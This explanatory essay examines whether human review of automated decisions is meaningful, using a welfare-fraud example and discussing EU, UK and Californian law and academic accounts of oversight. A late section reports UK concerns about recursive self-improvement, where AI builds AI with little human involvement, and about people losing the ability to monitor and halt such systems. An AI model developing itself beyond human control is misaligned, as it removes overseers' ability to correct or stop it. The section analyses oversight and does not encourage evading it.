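The random claims might also reveal fraud that the software misses, but checking them would mean investigating people against whom the agency has no evidence.

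Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives no minimum review time per case, because the time needed depends on the context. It says that daily quotas can leave reviewers too little time, and that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention. Like the EDPS, it recognises that fear of the consequences can stop reviewers from overruling an algorithm, and it adds that a strict hierarchy can do the same.

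The competence condition could be hard to meet. Reviewers should understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results, and the draft's questions include whether they know basic statistics and could make the decision without the algorithm. In medicine, for example, one person may not be able to master both the subject and the software. In such cases the authority suggests a team, with some members judging the person's situation and others judging the algorithm's output. However, each group may assume that the other has found any errors.

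All this advice treats meaningfulness as a matter of degree, with an intervention becoming more meaningful as the person gets more time, better information and more discretion. But Article 22 requires a yes-or-no answer, and the draft doesn't indicate how many of its conditions a process can fail before the decision counts as solely automated. A decision by a caseworker with good training, full authority and four minutes per file might count either way. This uncertainty is perhaps unavoidable in guidance that covers everything from warehouse shifts to medical care, but it leaves even honest organisations unsure how their decisions will be classified, and dishonest ones can exploit it.

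The draft also warns that an organisation can work through every question about its reviewers and still overlook that the decision itself is unethical, or that it should not have been made with an algorithm.

### The UK lowers the stakes

Where people review decisions in name only, EU courts and regulators have mostly responded by scrutinising whether their involvement is enough to stop the decision counting as automated. The UK has kept a threshold for human involvement, but whether a decision meets it now makes less legal difference.

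In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law. Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement. It names one factor, how far the decision rests on profiling, which resembles the concern in SCHUFA. If the caseworker's decision rests on little more than a fraud score, her involvement looks less meaningful.

The larger change is that the new rules generally allow solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards. The old rule prohibited them unless an exception applied. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about solely automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make further rules.

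A British version of the welfare agency could therefore let its software stop payments without a caseworker, as long as it had an ordinary legal basis, used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards. It would have less reason to employ someone just to approve the software's decisions as a formality. But the man with the odd payroll record would more often have his case reviewed by a person only if he asked, after his payments had stopped.

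He would also have to know that there was something to ask about. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights, and it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It had heard of AI systems flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It listed the limits of human oversight and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections.

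People's ignorance matters particularly for a threshold because the organisation is the first to judge whether its own reviewer did enough. If it decides that she did, it doesn't have to tell the claimant that the decision was automated, and he is unlikely to challenge a classification he has never heard of. An organisation that judges itself generously could therefore go unnoticed for years.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objects that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks. It argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm. The British rules on automated decisions require the organisation that makes the decision to provide the safeguards. If a human review fails because a developer's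 system produced a misleading score, those rules may hold the wrong party responsible, or only one of the parties at fault.

### California's definition

California's privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making in 2025. They apply to businesses, so they would cover a lender or a private employer but not a public welfare agency. They define human involvement more directly than the GDPR does. A human reviewer must:

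- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is close to the European guidelines' test, but it is in the rules themselves. A business that uses the technology without this kind of human involvement for a significant decision, such as one about a loan or a job, must notify people beforehand and explain its use on request. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when they can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

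An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Suppose a loan officer reads each file properly but gives a credit score far more weight than anything else. Her review would probably take the lender outside the Californian rules. In the EU, the credit agency's score might still be an automated decision because she draws strongly on it. The Californian definition is clearer for businesses to apply, but it is less likely to cover decisions in which a conscientious reviewer relies heavily on a score.

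### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the data half of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendment already in force. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions, and to make the exception for contracts easier to use.

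That exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. An online lender could employ people to assess its loan applications, so on a strict reading it is hard to argue that full automation is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, the fact that a person could also make the decision would no longer rule out the exception.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention "reduced to a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". This danger seems real for the right to have a person review a decision after it is made. A lender that automated every decision would need reviewers only for the applicants who asked for review, and it might employ too few. But a lender that can lawfully automate its decisions in full has less reason to pretend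 that a person made them.

The member states resisted the broader change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. In April 2026, the Council of the EU confirmed in an explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that the next compromise preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the provision's character as a right.

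The member states kept the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains how to read it. In the May version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital restates the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, then explains that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. This would help the online lender but not the welfare agency, which has no contract with its claimants. Neither document redefines meaningful human involvement.

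The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. If the mandate follows the spring drafts on this point, the Council will defend the right itself in negotiations but accept a wider exception for contracts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and that the German government objected mainly to weak protection of trade secrets.

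The mandate does not change the law, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament.

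## What is human oversight meant to guard against?

The welfare agency's caseworker might be there to catch false flags, to hear the claimant's side, or to answer for the decision if it turns out badly. These are different jobs, and lawmakers rarely specify which one they have in mind. Article 14 of the AI Act refers only to preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play, and note that there could be others:

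| Role | What the caseworker would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Reject wrong flags, allow for unusual circumstances, counteract bias |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person rather than a record |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the agency has done something about the risks |
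| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep her job |
| Interface | Help claimants to deal with the software |

One person often fills several of these roles at once. Only some of the roles concern accuracy, and the "warm body" role benefits the caseworker rather than the claimant.

### Wrong and unsafe outputs

The simplest reason to add a person is that software makes mistakes. Crootof and colleagues cite the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), which the state's unemployment insurance agency used to find fraud. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. After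 a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

The large gap between the two figures doesn't show how many errors the reviewers prevented, because the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. A process that falsely accuses 440 people in every 1,000 is still terrible. Reviewers probably can't make up for a system this bad, so the AI Act has good reason to set separate requirements for data and accuracy.

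People who oversee physical systems are often there to take over in an emergency. If an autopilot sends a plane into a dive, the pilots should be able to fly it themselves. Crootof and colleagues class this as a resilience role. It requires different abilities from checking files, because a pilot may have nothing to correct for hundreds of flights and then have to act within seconds.

### Discrimination

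Researchers have found that some facial analysis software makes more errors with Black women than with White men. Crootof and colleagues think worries about unequal treatment may explain why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado want a person to verify facial recognition matches. Corrêa and colleagues give another example from border control, where police officers review an AI system's analysis of airline passenger records before deciding whom to investigate, partly to counterbalance the system's bias.

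This can work when the error is visible in a single case, such as when two faces plainly don't match, but many kinds of discrimination only show up across many cases. For example, the welfare software might catch 80% of the fraud in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 80% of its flags might be correct in both. If 100 people in the first group have committed fraud, the software flags 80 of them and 20 honest people. If 200 people in the second group have committed fraud, it flags 160 of them and 40 honest people. An honest claimant then has a 2.2% chance of a false flag in the first group (20 out of 900) and a 5% chance in the second (40 out of 800).

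As the American law professor Aziz Huq explains in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the common measures of false positives generally can't all be equal across groups at once. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept. The caseworker is badly placed to make that choice, because she sees one file at a time and may never notice the pattern. She may also be prejudiced. Replacing the software with people wouldn't remove the problem, because their errors can fall unevenly too. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person's value in overcoming bias depends on how biased people and software are in the field concerned. A manager who looks at the totals for each group may be a better safeguard against discrimination than a caseworker who checks every flag.

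### The unusual case

A rule that is sound in general can also give the wrong result for a particular person. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a system calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. This is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for the refusal. Corrêa and colleagues describe a pupil with poor marks who turns out to have a learning disability or to be looking after siblings at home. A teacher who talks to the pupil can find this out and extend a deadline.

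Huq tests the argument on a case publicized by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but argues that such sympathetic cases can mislead, because a right to human review also changes the outcome for everyone else who uses it.

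Suppose software refuses 200 applications, 20 of them wrongly, and all 200 applicants appeal to an official. She corrects 15 of the wrong refusals but also grants 18 of the 180 applications that the software rightly refused, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 23. Huq calls undeserving applicants who win their appeals "Elizabeth Taylors". He expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, so the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one.

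Huq's main historical example is American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very elementary algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. He also cites research in which human overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

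Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, though. Refusing housing to someone who qualifies may do much more harm than granting it to someone who doesn't, in which case 23 errors could be better than 20. Huq is right that wrongly granting housing has victims too, since the home could have gone to a person in need. But how to weigh the two errors is a moral question that comparing net error rates can't settle.

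Huq also argues that letting people offer new facts has little point when the law has fixed in advance which facts matter. That may be true of someone who wants an exception to the rule, but the man with the odd payroll record accepts that his income determines his benefit. He is complaining that the agency has the wrong income on file.

Huq prefers to remedy such errors by auditing and improving the system, because correcting one case at a time can leave a bad system in place for longer. He concedes in passing that individual reviews might help diagnose system-wide problems. This concession seems important because someone had to look at Catherine Taylor's file before anyone knew that the check had failed her, and an agency that never examines individual cases may not know what to audit for.

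### The MABA-MABA trap

The case for adding a person to an automated system often rests on the idea that people and machines have complementary strengths. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better in air traffic control, such as improvising, and what machines do better, such as routine, repetitive tasks. Engineers came to call this approach "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at".

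Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers fall into a trap when they add a person to an automated system, because the combination can easily have the weaknesses of both. The person may slow the software down and bring in her own biases, while the software works too fast for her to consider the circumstances of each case. Adding a person seems like the obvious solution to lawmakers because software is fast and consistent but fails in unfamiliar situations, while people are flexible.

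Adding software also changes the person's job. The caseworker used to investigate claims from the beginning. Now she monitors the software's flags, and people are bad at staying vigilant for long periods. If she rarely investigates a claim from scratch, she may gradually lose the skill she needs to recognise a bad flag. It is also odd for an organisation to ask people to supervise a system that it introduced because it expected the system to outperform them.

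When a system that combines people and machines fails, the person can look like the cause. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, and part of it melted. But an instrument had shown them that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Although the pilots were in the loop, they had little chance of overseeing the system effectively.

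Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine together, citing American railway rules as a model. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity to process information. The system must give the operator timely feedback about what it is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that these can later be checked against experience. Rules this detailed are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that they may be less justified where lives aren't at stake. Even so, a welfare agency could easily record its assumption that a caseworker needs four minutes per file, and later check whether that is true.

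### Respect for the person affected

Some people would object to an automated decision about their livelihood even if the software were more accurate than any caseworker. They argue that such a decision reduces a person to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow", and so treats the person as an object. In Europe, this is one of the main arguments for a right to a human decision.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the argument from a weak one. In the strong form, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weak form, the person matters because of what they do, such as considering the claimant's circumstances or letting him contest the decision.

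The strong form is hard to defend by itself. A caseworker who confirms a flag without reading the file has made a human decision, but she has hardly shown the claimant any respect. Requiring her to at least pay attention begins to rely on what she does, which is the weak form. And if what she does is what matters, software might one day do some of it too.

Huq doubts that people reliably treat each other with more respect than machines do. A claimant may have to describe his troubles to a powerful stranger, who might be prejudiced or just dislike him. Huq suggests that an impersonal system might spare welfare recipients some of the stigma they already face. He cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He notes that a defendant can find a court as baffling as an algorithm. If a demand for human review rests only on the wish to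 deal with a human, he considers it little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share.

Huq offers this mostly as a possibility, and it probably varies between claimants. If so, it may be best to let people choose. A right to request human review or to opt out of an automated decision does that better than a rule that always puts a caseworker between the claimant and the software.

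A related argument is that the state should judge people as individuals, not by the statistics of a group they belong to. Huq replies that sensible human judgement relies on generalisations too, and that governments use population-wide evidence all the time, for instance to require seat belts. But he distinguishes predicting what someone will do from finding out what someone has done.

To explain it, he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, has good statistical grounds for believing the screen is blue, but would believe this whatever colour it was. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had not been blue.

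Software that flags a claimant because he resembles people who have committed fraud is in the owner's position. It flags him whether or not he is guilty, even if 80% of people with his pattern of records are. Phoning his former employer is more like looking at the screen, because the answer is likely to depend on whether he still had the job. Huq observes that penalties based on resemblance deter people poorly, since being honest doesn't protect anyone from them.

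He doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision. Most of the government uses of machine learning he considers are predictions, and software can use individual evidence too. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. That last point seems too quick, because an innocent claimant has an obvious interest in a finding that depends on the claimant's own actions. But to be protected, the claimant needs a right to have the facts of the case checked, and software could do some of that checking.

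Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves it to later work to define when a system also satisfies due process, privacy and equality. He would exclude machines from decisions that have too little past data, no measurable outcome to predict, or an ethical component. Unlike a right based on dignity, these limits may shift as AI becomes more capable, because they reflect the machine learning of 2020.

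### A human face without a human decision

A claimant who speaks to a caseworker will naturally assume that she can change the decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the question of whether a person is in the loop from the question of whether there appears to be one:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
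| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

"Skeuomorphic" describes a design that imitates an older technology, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also apply the word to people. For example, a clerk at an American motor vehicle office may tell a driver that the insurance card has to be on paper, with no exceptions. The driver might think that a good argument or an emotional appeal could help, but the clerk has no authority to depart from the rules. Faux automation is the reverse, in which people do work that a machine appears to do. Delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to steer themselves but took directions every few seconds from workers in Colombia.

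If people only appear to be making a decision, the claimant can lose his chance to contest it. He may spend his only phone call pleading with someone who can't help, and never look for the official who can. The false appearance also makes democratic debate harder, because voters can't decide whether they want a service automated if it looks as though people still run it. Organisations have a reason to keep up the appearance. According to a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman that Crootof and colleagues cite, people tend to see legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI is involved.

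Yet a person who can't change the decision can still be worth having. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a family who were upset when a doctor used a video screen on a robot to tell a patient that he would soon die. The family objected to how the news was delivered, not to how the hospital reached the prognosis. A welfare agency could similarly employ someone to explain the software's decisions kindly. This would respect claimants as long as she told them that she couldn't change the decision, and who could.

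### Decisions for which nobody answers

If software wrongly stops a payment, punishing the software serves no purpose. Corrêa and colleagues explain that liability exists to compensate victims and deter harmful conduct, and that an AI system can neither pay compensation nor be deterred. Putting a person in charge of the decision therefore seems to ensure that someone is responsible.

The law can also hold the agency or the provider liable without any caseworker. Relying on a caseworker for accountability can put responsibility on the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues use the researcher M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

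The 2017 collision involving the American destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors, shows how this can happen. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed some safeguards and let crew members transfer steering control by accident. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

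Crootof and colleagues accept that an overseer can fairly bear responsibility if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Recent work on civil liability turns a similar idea into a legal test. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spanish and French law in an article that features in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). Silva Urdaneta argues that a signature is not enough, and that an operator has effective control only with:

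- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene.

In this account, poor oversight alone doesn't make anyone liable, because the victim must still show that it caused the harm. Liability also doesn't pass automatically to the deployer or provider when the operator lacked control. A court has to ask who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions. Breaches of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may help show that someone fell below the expected standard of care, but they aren't conclusive.

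Suppose the caseworker had fifteen seconds per flag, confirmed the one against the man with the odd payroll record, and now faces a claim for damages. She had an override button and knew how to use it, but had no real opportunity to disagree. The agency set her workload, so it is a more plausible defendant than she or the software's provider is. The man would still have to show that a proper review would have changed the outcome. If it would only probably have cleared him, a court might apply the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing a real prospect of a better outcome.

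### A system that nobody can stop

Some systems can do a lot of damage before anyone reviews a decision, and a person may help just by slowing them down. For example, Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. The person wouldn't have to be better than the software at choosing trades, because the delay itself would reduce the risk. Huq thinks a similar argument might justify keeping people involved in drone strikes, if this led armed forces to carry out fewer of them.

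In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was worried about a much larger danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. People might not fully understand the resulting systems or be able to guarantee control over them.

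At a parliamentary committee, the MP Liam Byrne asked the Prime Minister about companies starting to use "AI to improve AI, without humans in the loop". The Prime Minister quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute reported that companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development, but it considered how far the process would go highly uncertain. In the same letter, the institute warned that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

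Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of its proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

Overseeing recursive self-improvement is very different from the caseworker's task. She reviews a decision about one claimant and can often find out whether it is right. In recursive self-improvement, people would need to control a process of research and development, and the danger could come from a model that nobody has yet released. AI would produce far more work than they could read, so they could hardly maintain control by approving each output. They would need ways to monitor the process, limits on what AI may do unattended, and someone with the authority and technical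 means to halt it.

Correcting software's errors does little to help people stop a dangerous AI, and vice versa. A caseworker who reviewed every flag perfectly would not make self-improving AI any safer, and a reliable way to halt a dangerous model would not restore anyone's benefits. The case for having a person correct errors weakens as software becomes more accurate, but more capable AI makes it more important to be able to stop it.

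Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". A company whose engineers fully controlled its models would keep humans in control in the technical sense, but it might not meet this political requirement.

### When the purposes conflict

The powers a human overseer needs depend on their role. Crootof and colleagues note that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs insight into them but no power to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame may need neither. An agency could therefore present its caseworker as a safeguard against errors even though she can only explain decisions, not change them.

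Even well-equipped overseers may have to sacrifice one purpose of oversight for another. If an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, a country might still accept some loss of accuracy to have a judge pass sentence, out of respect for the defendant. That trade makes sense only where someone's dignity is at stake. Dignity gives no reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile, as Crootof and colleagues point out. Accountability can also conflict with accuracy, because a caseworker who fears blame for overruling the software may confirm flags that she doubts.

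Other conflicts are harder to see because people have reasons to hide them. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented" to "artificial" intelligence, to emphasise that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. Doctors may well catch errors that software makes, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Crootof and colleagues want such motives stated openly, because concern about errors could also support stricter performance standards for the software, with fewer jobs for doctors.

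They recommend that lawmakers state which roles the person should fill, or require designers and deployers to do so. Regulators could reward a well-supported statement with lighter scrutiny and penalise a false one. Writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, they inferred a mixture of corrective and dignitary aims from its oversight article, and found it odd that the draft used a product safety framework to protect dignity. A product safety regulator can count the false flags a caseworker catches but has no comparable way to measure whether she treated the claimants with respect.

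## What makes oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

If the welfare agency has decided that its caseworker is there to catch false flags, it still needs to know whether she can. Researchers and regulators disagree about how to judge this. Some look at her power to change the outcome, and others at her knowledge and motives, at whether the whole system responds to good reasons, or at how the agency organises her work. The same arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another.

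### Power over the outcome

The simplest test is whether a person can affect the decision. Baum and Laux distinguish between gates and switches. An earlier version of this distinction separates first-degree overseers, who can change the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. On Facebook, for example, a moderator who decides whether a post comes down is a first-degree overseer. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against such decisions, is a second-degree overseer.

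The caseworker who must confirm each flag is a first-degree overseer. An official who hears the claimant's appeal and an auditor who reviews last month's decisions are both second-degree overseers. If appeals take eight weeks, the caseworker can spare the man with the odd payroll record eight weeks without income, whereas the appeals official can only order the agency to pay him back. The two jobs also need different skills. The caseworker has to know the benefit rules and how to question an employer, while an auditor may need enough statistics to notice that false flags mostly affect one group.

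This test can also cover people who never see a file. If the software's developers lower its threshold for flagging a claim from a 90% estimated probability of fraud to 80%, more claimants will face an investigation. On a strict reading, the developers are first-degree overseers too, because they have changed the outcome for those claimants. It is less clear that the law should give them an overseer's duties, although the case for doing so is stronger if nobody at the agency can undo the effects of their choices.

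The test's weakness is that it ignores how people use their power. Baum and Laux count someone whose sign-off the process needs as a person in the loop, however routine the sign-off is. So a caseworker who confirms a flag in two seconds has as much power as a colleague who phones the employer first. They also point out that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they judge a case independently or only through the system. Power over the outcome is therefore best seen as a minimum requirement. The appeals official's oversight is nominal if the agency can ignore her rulings, but even if they are binding, she may not be reading the appeals.

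### The overseer's knowledge, attention and motives

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, keep the requirement of power and add three more. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer can do this reliably, they argue, if and only if she meets four conditions:

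- **Causal power.** She can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. For the caseworker, this means that rejecting a flag really does keep the payment going. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". One that works but would be expensive to press is a real option.
- **Epistemic access.** She has sufficient knowledge of her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She may be unsure about some things, as long as she knows enough for the task.
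- **Self-control.** She can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack self-control in this sense, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to the interests of everyone concerned.

The four conditions are easier to tell apart in real failures. The EDPS describes several cases in which people were nominally involved but at least one condition seems to have been missing:

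| Case | What was missing |
|---|---|
| In 2020 an algorithm adjusted English pupils' exam grades, and the regulator's external advisory group could not change how it was applied | Causal power |
| Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly had too little training to interpret a tool's scores for the risk of domestic violence | Epistemic access |
| The safety driver of an Uber test car was reportedly watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 | Self-control |
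| Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, worked to targets that rewarded the number of notices | Fitting intentions |

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for something. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. To show why intentions matter, they describe a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has the power, knowledge and self-control to be fully responsible for what he does, but he makes the risk worse.

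The formula also affects who can be blamed. If the caseworker has fifteen seconds per flag, she can't know enough about each claimant to be an effective overseer or to be morally responsible for the wrongful stoppages she misses. An agency that wants to hold her to account must therefore give her most of what she needs to be effective. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk, and they warn against equating their definition with legal responsibility.

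The definition is harder to apply when the overseer's ignorance is her own fault. Suppose the agency gives the caseworker a clear manual and a day to read it, and she spends the day on her phone. She then lacks the knowledge to recognise a bad flag, so a simple reading of the definition would excuse her. The natural answer is that she is responsible for choosing not to read the manual, and therefore for the mistakes that result. But that answer depends on more than her state of mind when she clicks "confirm".

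The definition also leaves open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues do this deliberately, because effectiveness comes in degrees and a factory robot needs closer control than a tool that ranks applications. They call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her context. Leaving the threshold open is reasonable in a definition that has to cover every kind of system, but a regulator would still have to set one to decide whether the caseworker meets Article 14.

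The four conditions do help identify what is going wrong. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that can strengthen or weaken them, from the design of the interface to tiredness. Some can do both. If the caseworker has to account for her decisions, she may pay more attention. But if she has to file a report each time she overrides the software, she may stop overriding it when she doubts she can explain herself well. Conflicting roles can also weaken her intentions. If she has a target for money recovered, she has a reason to want the flags to be right.

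*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, builds on this account by exploring how a user interface can support the four conditions. The EDPS also adopts the conditions, but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. The change matters for a caseworker who is alert and well informed but expects to lose her job if she rejects too many flags. She has no trouble concentrating, but only her employer can give her the freedom to reject flags without risking her job.

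### A system that responds to human reasons

The tests so far assume that somebody reviews the system's output. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven address the more basic question of what it takes for people to control a system at all. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They developed these for autonomous weapons but intended them to apply more widely, starting with self-driving cars.

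Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply the same two conditions to the people and the machine together.

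**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To do this, it must also respond reliably to the relevant facts, including in situations that haven't come up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the difference between the animals even though all its answers were right.

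The fraud software can fail in the same way. The agency's reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant has income he hasn't declared. To track that reason, the system must meet two conditions:

- If the man had undeclared income, the agency would stop his payment.
- If he had no undeclared income, the agency would not stop his payment.

The software meets the first condition whenever his employer reports his wages. It fails the second, because it would also flag him if he had lost his job and the employer had kept reporting wages. It relies on the payroll record, which is usually but not always right about whether he has a job.

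The caseworker can repair this. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" in this theory includes the people and the organisation around the software. If she phones the employer before she confirms a flag, the agency's decision depends on whether the man had the job, even though the flag doesn't. The agency could instead have the software send the employer an automatic query and drop the flag if the job had ended. Simplifying the surroundings can also achieve tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the agency could restrict the software to claims with recent payroll data.

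Meaningful control doesn't require a person to watch each decision. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes a shift from a causal link between controller and machine to a more abstract one, in which the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. In the weapons debate, some critics held that a human operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement, but agree that the weapons of the time could not track the reasons that the laws of war require.

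**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. The same idea applies to the caseworker who never read her manual.

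The same person should meet both conditions. Suppose the software's developers know that it does badly with people who have just lost a job, but assume that the agency will deal with this. The agency's director accepts that she answers for wrongful stoppages, but believes that the software hardly ever makes mistakes. She would act on the danger if she knew about it, but the developers who do know don't feel that preventing it is their job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers and commanders of an autonomous weapon. They see tracing as a way to put somebody in a position to prevent the harm, as well as a way to find someone to blame.

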